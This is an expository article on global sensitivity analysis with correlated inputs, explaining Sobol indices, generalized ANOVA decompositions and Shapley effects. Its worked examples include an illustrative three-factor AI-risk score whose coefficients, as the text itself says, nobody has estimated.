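# Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs

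## What Sobol indices measure and why correlation breaks them

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how uncertainty about a model's inputs leads to uncertainty about its output. The model can be anything that takes in quantities and returns a number, such as a reactor simulation, an economic forecast, or a one-line formula that combines expert judgements into a risk estimate. An input, or factor, is an uncertain quantity that the analyst describes by a probability distribution. Global sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary at once over their distributions and compares how much each has to do with the spread of the output. Engineers use the results to decide which quantities deserve better measurement and which they can safely fix at a single value.

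The best-known branch of sensitivity analysis measures uncertainty by variance. Its standard tools are the Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol' introduced around 1990. If the inputs are independent, his method divides the output variance into shares that sum to 100%. If they are correlated, the shares can sum to far more or far less than 100%, and two indices for the same model can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. The Shapley effect, an index from cooperative game theory, is the proposed remedy for these problems.

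### Explained and unexplained variance

The model is $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$, with output $Y$ and inputs $X_1, \dots, X_d$. If an analyst learned the exact value of one input, $X_i$, her best guess at $Y$ would move from the overall mean to the conditional expectation $E[Y \mid X_i]$, the average of $Y$ over all cases with that value of $X_i$. The conditional variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_i)$ measures the spread that would remain around the new guess. Both quantities depend on $X_i$, so before she learns its value she can only work out how far her guess is likely to move and how much spread to expect afterwards. By the law of total variance, the output variance is the sum of the variance of her best guess, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])$, and the average variance that remains around it, $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_i)]$.

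$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_i)]$$

The first term on the right is the variance that $X_i$ explains, and the second is the variance it leaves unexplained. The same identity holds if a set of inputs replaces $X_i$, whether or not the inputs are independent. Correlation becomes a problem later, when the analyst tries to add explained variances across inputs.

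All the Sobol indices come from this identity. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, set them out in a form that allows for dependence. The closed Sobol index of a set of inputs u is the share of output variance that the whole set explains, including everything those inputs reveal about others:

$$S_u^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

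The first-order Sobol index $S_i$ is the closed index of a single input, so it gives the share of variance that the analyst can expect to vanish if she learns that input and nothing else. The total Sobol index starts from the other end. It is the share she can expect to remain if she learns every input except $X_i$, a set that the formula writes as $X_{-i}$:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 1 - S_{-i}^{\mathrm{clo}}$$

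A model that multiplies its inputs shows why first-order and total indices are both useful. Let Y be the product of two independent standard normal inputs, so that all of its variance comes from their interaction. Learning one input does not change the best guess of Y, because the other is as likely to be negative as positive, so both first-order indices are zero. But when only one input is known, all of the variance remains on average, so both total indices are 100%.

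### Why the shares add up under independence

The justification for calling these quantities shares is older than Sobol's work. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that a function of independent inputs (with finite variance) splits in exactly one way into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all of them together. Statisticians know this as the functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. The terms come from a recursion, which Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, write out as follows:

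$$f_0 = E[Y], \qquad f_i = E[Y \mid X_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0, \quad \dots$$

Each term holds what its inputs explain jointly, minus what smaller groups of them had already explained.

With independent inputs, any two of these terms are orthogonal, which for terms with mean zero means they are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so Var(Y) splits into non-negative pieces, one for each set of inputs. The first-order index of an input is the piece for that input alone. The total index adds up every piece that involves the input, alone or in an interaction, so it is never smaller than the first-order index. The two are equal if the model has no interactions.

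### The three-factor example

Take a score Y for the logarithm of the risk from advanced AI, built from three inputs:

$$Y = R + 2D + T$$

R is the weakness of the response by governments and companies. D is the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. T is the shortness of timelines, meaning how soon very capable systems arrive. Each is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and R is independent of the other two. The numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has estimated these coefficients.

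Suppose first that D and T are uncorrelated as well. The functional ANOVA terms are then R, 2D and T, with variances 1, 4 and 1. The output variance is 6, and the shares are 66.7% for D and 16.7% each for T and R. There are no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal.

Now suppose D and T have a correlation of 0.5. Rapid progress in AI capabilities could produce this correlation by bringing powerful systems sooner and also making them harder to align. The correlation adds twice the covariance of 2D and T to the variance of Y. This is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the variance rises from 6 to 8.

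With standard normal variables at this correlation, the best guess at T given D is 0.5D, and the best guess at D given T is 0.5T. The best guess at Y given D is therefore 2D + 0.5D = 2.5D, which has variance 6.25, or 78.1% of the total variance of 8. Given T, it is T + 2 × 0.5T = 2T, which has variance 4, or 50%. R still explains a variance of 1, which is now 12.5%. These three first-order indices sum to 141%.

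Once T is known, the variance that remains in D is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With R and T known, the remaining output variance is therefore that of 2D at a fixed T, 4 × 0.75 = 3, so D's total index is 37.5% of the output variance. With R and D known, 0.75 remains, so T's total index is 9.4%. With T and D known, 1 remains, so R's is again 12.5%. The total indices sum to 59%. Iooss and Prieur's general formulas for linear models with Gaussian inputs give the same values.

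| Input | Correlation 0: first-order and total | Correlation 0.5: first-order | Correlation 0.5: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, alignment difficulty | 66.7% | 78.1% | 37.5% |
| T, shortness of timelines | 16.7% | 50.0% | 9.4% |
| R, weakness of the response | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Sum | 100% | 141% | 59% |

So T beats R by four to one on the first-order index and loses to it on the total index. Neither figure is a mistake. T is a good clue to D, and D carries the largest coefficient in the model, so a large part of what an analyst gains by learning T is news about alignment difficulty. If she already knows D, that news is stale, and T has only its own small remainder to offer. R tells her nothing about the other inputs and they tell her nothing about R, which is why its two indices coincide. (Its share has dropped from 16.7% to 12.5% although nothing about R has changed; the variance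 around it grew.)

The closed indices of the pairs show where the surplus and the shortfall come from. D and T together explain 87.5% of the variance, D and R 90.6%, and T and R 62.5%. For D and T, that is 7 units of variance. Their first-order contributions are 6.25 and 4, which add up to 3.25 more than 7, and their total contributions are 3 and 0.75, which add up to 3.25 less than 7. Either input can explain these 3.25 units by itself, so the first-order indices count them twice, once for each input, and the total indices leave them out.

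Hart and Gremaud prove that an input's total index equals the relative squared error of the best possible approximation to Y that does not use that input, and this interpretation holds even when inputs are correlated. The error is 9.4% without T and 37.5% without D. Without both it is 87.5%, nearly twice the sum of the separate errors, because T and D can each partly substitute for the other when only one is missing. This could not happen with independent inputs, for which the total index of a group is at most the sum of the individual total indices.

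### Many decompositions of one model

The functional ANOVA no longer produces proper shares when the inputs are correlated. Running the same recursion on the correlated example gives the terms 2.5D for D, 2T for T, R for R, and −0.5D − T for the interaction between D and T. The equation contains no such interaction, and the term only subtracts what the first two terms counted twice. The variances of the four terms are 6.25, 4, 1 and 1.75, which add up to 13, but the variance of the output is 8. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work through the same case with general coefficients and also find that the terms are not orthogonal and that their mean squares do not add up to the variance of the function.

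If each term is credited with its covariance with Y, the shares sum to 100%, with 78.1% for D, 50% for T, 12.5% for R and −40.6% for the interaction. Hart and Gremaud also find a negative interaction share, exactly −ρ, for the sum of two standard normal inputs with a positive correlation ρ. They remark that the indices can then no longer be read as contributions to variance. The negative share does explain how an input's first-order index can exceed its total index. For T, the first-order index is 50%, and adding the interaction's −40.6% gives a total index of 9.4%.

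Other terms besides the recursion's also add up to Y. The plain terms 2D, T and R do, and so do 2.5D, R and T − 0.5D, where the last is the part of T that D does not predict. These last three are uncorrelated with each other, so their variances of 6.25, 1 and 0.75 add up to the full 8. But 2T, R and 2D − T are uncorrelated too, and they give T a variance of 4 and the rest of D a variance of 3. The division therefore depends on which input the analyst decorrelates from the other. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, make this criticism of all methods that decorrelate the inputs one after another.

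When the inputs are independent, this freedom disappears because the recursion, the plain terms and every order of decorrelation all return the same pieces. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) credits the statisticians Charles Stone and Giles Hooker with clarifying why: independence makes the terms mutually orthogonal, so the analyst does not have to impose orthogonality to determine them. Orthogonality generally fails under realistic correlations. The closed Sobol index of a group of dependent inputs is still an expected reduction in variance, by the law of total variance, but it is no longer a portion that belongs to those inputs alone. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the index can no longer be interpreted as the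 percentage of variance that the group explains.

### The Stone-Hooker ANOVA and its two faults

Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007 used a weaker requirement, hierarchical orthogonality, to single out one decomposition. Each term need only be orthogonal to the terms for smaller subsets of its own inputs. For example, the interaction of D and T must be uncorrelated with the D term and with the T term, but those two may be correlated with each other.

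Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that such a decomposition exists and is unique if the joint density meets a certain condition. They defined each term's generalized index as its variance plus its covariances with the terms that are not nested with it, all divided by the variance of Y. The indices sum to 1 and reduce to the ordinary Sobol indices under independence. In the three-factor example, the requirement rules out the spurious interaction and leaves the terms 2D, T and R. The covariance of 2D and T is 1, so the indices are (4 + 1)/8 = 62.5% for D, (1 + 1)/8 = 25% for T and 1/8 = 12.5% for R.

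The results for the paper's own test cases look just as reasonable. For the model $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, with inputs that follow a mixture of an independent and a correlated normal distribution, the exact generalized indices are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, which sum to 1. Estimates of the classical indices, averaged over 50 simulations of 1,000 observations each, were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which sum to 1.7. The generalized index can also be split into useful parts. Of the 0.39 for each input, 0.25 comes from the variance of its own term and 0.14 from covariance with the other.

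Owen and Prieur nevertheless reject this ANOVA as a basis for measuring importance, though Prieur was one of the three people who had proved it unique. They find two faults in it.

One problem is that importance can be negative. If the correlation between D and T in the example is changed to −0.8, the output variance falls to 2.8. T's index is then its own variance of 1 plus a covariance of −1.6, divided by 2.8, or −21.4%. D gets 85.7% and R gets 35.7%. A fourth input that was independent of the others and had no effect on Y would have an index of zero, and so would rank above T. This is hard to defend, since learning T removes 12.9% of the variance whether the analyst learns it first or last. Chastaing and colleagues acknowledge that the generalized indices are unbounded and can be negative. They suggest reading the variance part as the full contribution of an input and the covariance part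 as a compensation for dependence, and they distinguish five cases by the sign and relative size of the two. They also concede that the conclusions may depend on this way of splitting the index, and leave the matter as an open problem.

The other problem is the density condition, which requires a constant M > 0 such that, for every split of the inputs into two groups, the joint density is everywhere at least M times the product of the two groups' own densities. Correlated Gaussian inputs violate this condition. If D and T have correlation 0.5, the joint density at D = 3 and T = −3 is about 1/7000 of what it would be under independence, and the ratio falls towards zero further out along the same line, so no positive M works. The condition also rules out holes, which are combinations of values that cannot occur together although each value can occur separately. Two dates have such a hole if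 one must precede the other, and Owen and Prieur give the equivalent example of a point distributed uniformly over a triangle.

Negative shares are a more serious fault than violations of the density condition. For Gaussian inputs, the condition fails only in the far tails, and Chastaing and colleagues show that mixing a joint density with its independent counterpart satisfies it at any positive mixing weight. An analyst could give the independent density a weight of 1% and hardly notice the difference. This repair doesn't work when some combinations of inputs are impossible, because the mixture would assign them positive probability. No similar repair prevents negative shares, which arise from ordinary distributions.

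### Later work on dependent inputs

In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove that a unique, hierarchically orthogonal decomposition exists under two assumptions milder than the density condition. The first is that two sets of inputs share only the information carried by the inputs they have in common, which rules out one input being an exact function of another. The second limits the strength of the dependence, using a matrix with a row and a column for each set of inputs. The diagonal entries are ones, and every other entry is the negative of the highest correlation that a function of one set can reach with a function of the other, after removing whatever depends only on the inputs they share. This matrix must be positive definite.

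For D and T, that highest correlation is 0.5, the same as the ordinary one, and the matrix satisfies the assumption. It would do so at any correlation short of ±1, so the assumption admits a correlated Gaussian pair, which the density condition excluded. For R, D and T together at correlation 0.5, however, the matrix is singular and the assumption fails, even though R is independent of the other two. The assumption is sufficient for the decomposition but not necessary, and splitting off R first and applying the theorem to D and T avoids the problem.

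This restores less uniqueness than the theorem might suggest. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that their construction chooses, at every step, the part of the function space orthogonal to what came before, and that another choice could lead to a different decomposition, so they call theirs "orthocanonical". The choice is a well-motivated convention. They also prove that its terms agree with those of the conditional-expectation recursion if and only if the inputs are independent, so the gap between 2D and 2.5D in the example remains.

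The shares can still be negative. The orthocanonical index of an input adds a structural part, the variance of its term, to a correlative part, the covariances with the other terms, and for T at correlation −0.8 the sum is −21.4%. As an alternative, Il Idrissi and colleagues propose measuring the two influences separately. The pure effect of an input is the share it would have if all the inputs were independent, scaled to the actual variance. The dependence effect measures how far the input's term in their decomposition lies from the orthogonal projection of Y, which for a single input is the conditional expectation minus the mean. In the example at correlation 0.5, the pure effects return to 66.7% for D, 16.7% for T and 16.7% for R. The dependence effects, in units of variance, are 0.25 for D (the term is 2D and the projection 2.5D), 1 for T (the term is T and the projection 2T) and 0 for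 R. Neither kind of effect can be negative. But the pure effects already add up to the whole variance, so an analyst who needs one ranking has to decide how to combine them with the dependence effects.

Computation is the other obstacle. Il Idrissi and colleagues derived exact formulas for two inputs that each take only the values 0 and 1, and named estimation as the first challenge to using the indices in practice. There has been progress for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Benard (2025) estimates a decomposition for these models by replacing the orthogonality constraints with weaker, discretized ones. The result is unique only because the algorithm also requires every term to be piecewise constant. For models in general, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck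 Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition as "a difficult and open problem", with closed formulas available only for independent inputs.

Owen and Prieur divide up the function's closed Sobol indices instead of decomposing the function itself. These indices exist for any joint distribution, even one whose support has holes, and a closed index never decreases when another input is added to its set of inputs.

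## How the Shapley effect divides the variance

Closed Sobol indices assign a value to every set of inputs, but the analyst wants one number for each input. Game theorists had already studied the same problem with players in place of inputs. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function, which gives the amount that any team of those players could earn on its own. A team without members earns nothing. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split the earnings when all the players work together. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes each player's share as an a priori evaluation of that player's prospects in the game.

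*Sobol’ Indices*, a 2016 conference lecture by the statistician Art Owen, gives a small example. Three people, A, B and C, can each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. If they join the team one at a time, and each is paid the amount by which the team's earnings rise when they join, a person's Shapley value is their average payment over all six possible orders. In the order A, B, C, A gets 4 million, B 5 million and C 6 million. In the order C, B, A, C gets 4 million, B 7 million and A 4 million. The averages over all six orders are 4.5 million for A, 5 million for B and 5.5 million for C.

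In sensitivity analysis the players are inputs, a team is a set of inputs whose values the analyst has learned, and the value function is the closed Sobol index of that set. The Shapley effect of an input is its average addition to explained variance over all orders in which the inputs could be learned, as a share of the output variance. With d inputs there are d! orders. If $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of inputs that come before $X_i$ in the order $\pi$, the effect is

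$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}} - S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{P_i(\pi)} \right]$$

Many orders put the same inputs before $X_i$ and differ only in how they arrange them. A set u can stand before $X_i$ in |u|! arrangements, where |u| is its number of members, and the inputs after $X_i$ have (d − |u| − 1)! arrangements. Collecting these orders turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over sets:

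$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{u \subseteq -\{i\}} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!} \left[ S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u \cup \{i\}} - S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u} \right]$$

With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two inputs alone, and 1/3 for both of them together. With $d$ inputs, the sets of each size have a combined weight of $1/d$. The term for the empty set contains the first-order index of $X_i$, and the term for all the other inputs contains its total index, so these two indices have a combined weight of only $2/d$. For ten inputs, the other 80% of the weight falls on cases where the analyst knows some but not all of the other inputs.

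### The three-factor example by hand

In the example Y = R + 2D + T, with a correlation of 0.5 between D and T, the output variance is 8. R adds 1 to the explained variance no matter when the analyst learns it, so only the relative order of D and T matters. In three of the six orders, D comes before T, so D adds 6.25 and T adds 0.75, for a total of 7 from the pair. In the other three orders, T adds 4 and D adds 3.

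| Input | Adds if D comes before T | Adds if T comes before D | Average | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, alignment difficulty | 6.25 | 3 | 4.625 | 57.8% |
| T, shortness of timelines | 0.75 | 4 | 2.375 | 29.7% |
| R, weakness of the response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |

The Shapley effect splits equally between D and T the 3.25 units that the first-order indices counted twice and the total indices left out. Adding 1.625 to each input's unshared variance gives D 3 + 1.625 = 4.625 and T 0.75 + 1.625 = 2.375. T's Shapley effect is a little more than twice R's, whereas its first-order index was four times R's and its total index was smaller than R's.

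But learning T removes 50% of the variance if D is still unknown and 9.4% if D is known. The 29.7% is the average of these two figures, and giving the two orders equal weight is an assumption. Il Idrissi (2021) quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players", and compares it to a uniform prior over the ways in which the players might bargain. An analyst who expects timelines to become clear years before alignment difficulty does is not ignorant in this sense. The figures for that order, 50% for T and then 37.5% for D, would describe her position better.

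### What the axioms require of inputs

Shapley derived his rule from conditions that a fair division should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Owen and Prieur use a version with four axioms. For model inputs they come to this:

1. Efficiency: the effects of all the inputs add up to the worth of the full set, which is the whole output variance.
2. Symmetry: two inputs have the same effect if each adds as much as the other to every set that contains neither of them.
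3. Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set has an effect of zero.
4. Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's effect under it is the sum of its effects under those two.

Efficiency is easy to check in the ordering form. In any one order the additions run from an explained variance of zero to 100%, so they sum to 100%, and so do their averages. Symmetry takes no account of coefficients or variances, only of what each input adds. The dummy axiom protects less than it may seem to, since an input that the equation doesn't use can still add something through its correlation with inputs that it does use. (Shapley himself needed only three axioms. As the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows, he worded efficiency so that it also covered dummies.)

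Additivity, the hardest of the four to picture, concerns sums of value functions. It doesn't generally apply to sums of outputs, because the explained variance of a sum is not in general the sum of the explained variances. It does apply to a model with several outputs if the analyst measures overall uncertainty by adding up their variances. An input's effect on the total, in units of variance, is then the sum of its effects on the separate outputs. Additivity also applies if the output is a sum of parts that depend on independent groups of inputs. The three-factor example has R in one part and 2D + T in the other, which is why the hand calculation could set R aside and treat D and T as a game for two players.

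The same rule can be derived without additivity, which may not be convincing as a principle of fairness. Efficiency and symmetry are enough if an input's credit can depend only on what that input adds to each set. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), which applies the method to the inputs of a decision function, replaces additivity with the requirement that each pair of inputs share equally in the gains from their interactions.

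The uniqueness result, however, applies to a rule for a whole class of games, and an analyst usually has just one game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the value of any given game even when applied only to its subgames and to the games that come from adding and subtracting these. For a model, a subgame is the situation in which the analyst can learn only some of the inputs. The axioms therefore determine the Shapley effects of a single model without reference to unrelated games.

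### From regression to sensitivity analysis

Statisticians were averaging over orders in linear regression well before anyone did so for computer models. R² is the share of the response's variance that a regression explains. When the predictors are correlated, the amount each one adds to R² depends on the order in which they enter. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging these increases over all orders in a 1980 textbook, and the measure is now called LMG, after their initials.

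*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) traces the later history of the proposal. William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, and other fields kept reinventing it. Chevan and Sutherland called their 1991 version hierarchical partitioning, and Budescu's dominance analysis of 1993 assigns each predictor exactly its LMG share. John Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning is the Shapley value, but Lipovetsky and Conklin still reinvented LMG in 2001, starting from game theory. Grömping suggests that mainstream statistics had not adopted the measure because it took a lot of computing and its original justification was ad hoc, though the axioms now provide a better justification.

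Owen brought the idea to sensitivity analysis in 2014. He replaced R² with the variance explained by the best prediction of any form, so the model no longer had to be linear, but he assumed independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the measure to dependent inputs and named it the "Shapley effect". They also showed in numerical experiments that the first-order and total indices, even together, can misrepresent how sensitive an output is to its inputs when the inputs are dependent or interact.

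Owen said in a 2016 talk that this work looked "super promising" because the formula stays valid when two inputs are identical, an input is constant, or the range of one input depends on the value of another. The one drawback he listed was that the calculation neither uses nor produces the separate terms of a functional ANOVA, so a Shapley effect measures an input's share of the variance but does not describe how the output varies with that input.

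### No negative shares

The Stone-Hooker ANOVA gave T a share of −21.4% when its correlation with D was −0.8. A Shapley effect cannot be negative, because learning one more input never lowers the explained variance. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_{u \cup \{i\}}]) - \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u]) = E\!\left[\mathrm{Var}\!\left(E[Y \mid X_{u \cup \{i\}}] \,\middle|\, X_u\right)\right] \ge 0$$

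The right-hand side is the average amount by which the best guess moves when the analyst, who already knows the inputs in u, also learns $X_i$. Every addition is therefore zero or more. The Shapley effect is an average of these additions, so it is also zero or more, and it is zero only if the input adds nothing to any set.

This protection comes from the value function, not from Shapley's averaging. For a model that adds up its inputs, Owen and Prieur consider an alternative value function, the variance of the sum of a set's members. The Shapley value of an input is then its covariance with the total, which can be negative. In the three-factor example with correlation −0.8, 2D alone has variance 4 and 2D + T has variance 1.8, so T adds −2.2 when it comes after D and 1 when it comes before D. The average is −0.6, or −21.4% of the output variance of 2.8, the same share that the Stone-Hooker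 ANOVA gave it. With explained variance as the value function, T adds 0.36 in either order and its effect is 12.9%.

Shapley effects also differ from other Shapley-based quantities in their value function. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) note that a value function for one particular case gives indices that explain a single prediction, whereas the variance gives indices of importance over the whole distribution. They see this flexibility as an advantage but say it has also fragmented the definitions, so two analysts who both report "Shapley values" for the same model may have measured different things.

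The Shapley effects stay the same if the worth of a set is instead the variance that remains when the analyst knows every input outside the set. For a single input, this worth is its total index, which for T and D is far from the first-order index. In the example, D now adds 3 if it comes before T and 6.25 if it comes after, the same two numbers as before but swapped. In general, what an input adds to the remaining variance in one order equals what it adds to the explained variance in the reverse order. Each order has exactly one reverse, so the averages agree. Song and colleagues proved this for any joint distribution. Estimators can also use either definition, and the one in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) uses the remaining variance.

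### Transformed and duplicated inputs

Owen and Prieur conclude that a one-to-one transformation of any or all of the inputs, with the model rewritten to match, leaves every Shapley effect unchanged. The analyst can always convert the transformed values back, so the explained variance of every set of inputs stays the same. For example, learning the logarithm of the number of years until a system arrives gives the same information as learning the number itself. This is convenient for elicited quantities, because experts can state timelines in years, in log years or as a rank on a scale without affecting the result.

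The guarantee covers transformations of each input on its own, but not mixtures of inputs. If the analyst replaces T by T − 0.5D, the part of T that D does not predict, the model becomes R + 2.5D + (T − 0.5D). Its inputs are then independent, and the effects are 78.1% for D and 9.4% for the new input. The output is the same random quantity as before, but the analyst has changed the list of quantities she treats as separate things to learn, and the division of variance always depends on that list.

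If two inputs determine each other, they have equal effects by symmetry, whatever their coefficients. Owen and Prieur give the extreme example of $10^6 x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always a million times $x_2$. Both effects are 50%, even though nearly all of the output seems to come from $x_1$. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because the output is a function of either input alone. In the three-factor example, the effects of D and T both approach 45% as their correlation approaches 1, and R keeps the remaining 10%.

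Total indices and Shapley effects can differ greatly when inputs are correlated. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, take the sum of two standard normal inputs with correlation 1. Both total indices are zero, since each input is redundant once the other is known, but both Shapley effects are 50%. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point with the invention of calculus. Without Newton, Leibniz would still have invented it, and vice versa, so each man's contribution is zero if measured by what would be lost without him, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them.

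Equal credit is a problem when some inputs are near-copies of others. Cho and Joseph point out, following earlier work by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that p perfectly correlated inputs each get 1/p of the variance, so they all look unimportant if p is large. Duplicates also take credit away from other inputs. Suppose the three-factor example included timelines twice, once in years and once in months. D would then come before both versions of T in only a third of the orders, so its average addition would fall from 4.625 to 4.083, or 51.0% of the variance. Each version of T would get 18.2%, for a total of 36.5%, compared with 29.7% for the single input, although the duplicate adds no information.

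### Linear models with Gaussian inputs

For most models an analyst has to estimate the explained variances by simulation. Linear models with jointly Gaussian inputs are an exception. If $Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j X_j$ and no input is an exact linear function of the others, Owen and Prieur prove that

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{u \subseteq -\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Y \mid X_u)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_i \mid X_u)}$$

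(They write the covariance with only the part of Y that the inputs in u leave undetermined, which gives the same value.) The fraction is the variance that $X_i$ explains once the analyst knows the inputs in u. It is a squared covariance divided by a variance because the best guess at Y is a linear function of the known inputs. For example, once D is known, T has variance 0.75 and its covariance with Y is also 0.75, so it adds 0.75²/0.75 = 0.75. Once T is known, D also has variance 0.75, but its covariance with Y is 1.5, so it adds 1.5²/0.75 = 3.

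When the inputs are Gaussian, all the conditional quantities come from their covariance matrix Σ. The covariance of two groups v and w, given u, is $\Sigma_{vw} - \Sigma_{vu}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}\Sigma_{uw}$, whatever values the inputs in u take. For non-Gaussian inputs, the conditional covariance can depend on those values, and then this formula does not hold.

For two correlated inputs with any number of independent ones beside them, the sum shrinks to a short expression. With unit variances, as in the example, D's effect in units of variance is

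$$\beta_D^2 + \rho\,\beta_D\beta_T + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\left(\beta_T^2 - \beta_D^2\right)$$

and T's is the same with the letters exchanged. At correlation 0.5 this is 4 + 1 − 0.375 = 4.625 for D and 1 + 1 + 0.375 = 2.375 for T. The first two terms are an input's own variance and half of the variance that the correlation adds to Y, and they coincide with the Stone-Hooker shares of 62.5% and 25%. The last term moves 0.375 units from the stronger input to the weaker one. Grömping, who derives the same expression for LMG, sees this equalization as a precaution against not knowing the causal structure behind the correlation. It is also what saves T from a negative share at correlation −0.8, where T's first two terms sum to −0.6 and the transfer is 0.96.

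Owen and Prieur worked out two non-Gaussian cases with the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence, and this one allows only weak dependence. For two uniform inputs, the expected value of one given the other is still linear, and the result agrees with the Gaussian formula at the same correlation and variances. For two exponential inputs, it is not linear. At the strongest dependence the copula allows, a correlation of 0.25, an input with coefficient 2 in a linear model accounts for 72.9% of the variance when the other input has coefficient 1. The Gaussian formula would give 73.4%. That is close enough for most purposes, but a stronger or asymmetric dependence, or a nonlinear model, could make the formula less accurate.

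Owen and Prieur also give an example in which some combinations of inputs are impossible, which the Stone-Hooker ANOVA could not handle. The output is the weight of a sea turtle, and the two inputs are whether it is carrying eggs and whether it is male. If half of the turtles carry eggs, a quarter are male and a quarter are neither, and the egg-carrying and male turtles weigh one unit more than the rest, their formula attributes 61.1% of the variance to eggs and 38.9% to sex. They concede that comparing the two inputs may seem unreasonable, but the formula allows it for anyone who wants to.

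### How interactions are shared

When the inputs are independent, the functional ANOVA splits the output variance into a non-negative piece for each set of inputs. The piece for a set u becomes explained only when the analyst has learned every member of u. In any given order, the whole piece therefore goes to whichever member comes last. Each member is last equally often, so on average each gets an equal part. Adding up the pieces, with $\sigma_u^2$ for the variance of the piece that belongs to u, gives Owen's result of 2014:

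$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}$$

The effect therefore lies between the first-order index, which leaves out the interactions, and the total index, which counts them in full. For the product of two independent standard normal inputs, where those indices are 0% and 100%, both Shapley effects are 50%. Sobol indices take less computation and can serve as bounds on Shapley effects as long as the inputs are independent.

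With dependent inputs, the same arithmetic works if each set's piece is defined as what the set explains minus the pieces of all its smaller subsets, but pieces can now be negative. For D and T at correlation 0.5, the joint piece is 7 − 6.25 − 4 = −3.25, and adding half of it to each input's first-order contribution gives 4.625 and 2.375. The effects still lie between the first-order and total indices, but the first-order index is now the larger one. Iooss and Prieur call this the "sandwich effect" and show that it holds for any two dependent inputs, even if the model adds a function of a third, independent input. It holds because only two orderings of the inputs matter, so each effect is the midpoint of the two indices.

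Their next model breaks the sandwich. It is $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, with three standard normal inputs, of which $X_1$ and $X_3$ have correlation ρ and $X_2$ is independent of both. The output variance is 2. What $X_3$ adds depends on what the analyst already knows:

| Already known | Variance that $X_3$ adds | Weight | At ρ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ρ² | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
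| $X_2$ | 1 + ρ² | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 − ρ² | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is (3 + ρ²)/6. It exceeds the first-order contribution ρ² when ρ² is below 3/5, and the total contribution 1 − ρ² when ρ² is above 3/7. The Shapley effect of $X_3$ is therefore larger than both indices when ρ² is between 3/7 and 3/5, or |ρ| is between about 0.655 and 0.775. At ρ² = 0.5, both indices are 25% and the Shapley effect is 29.2%.

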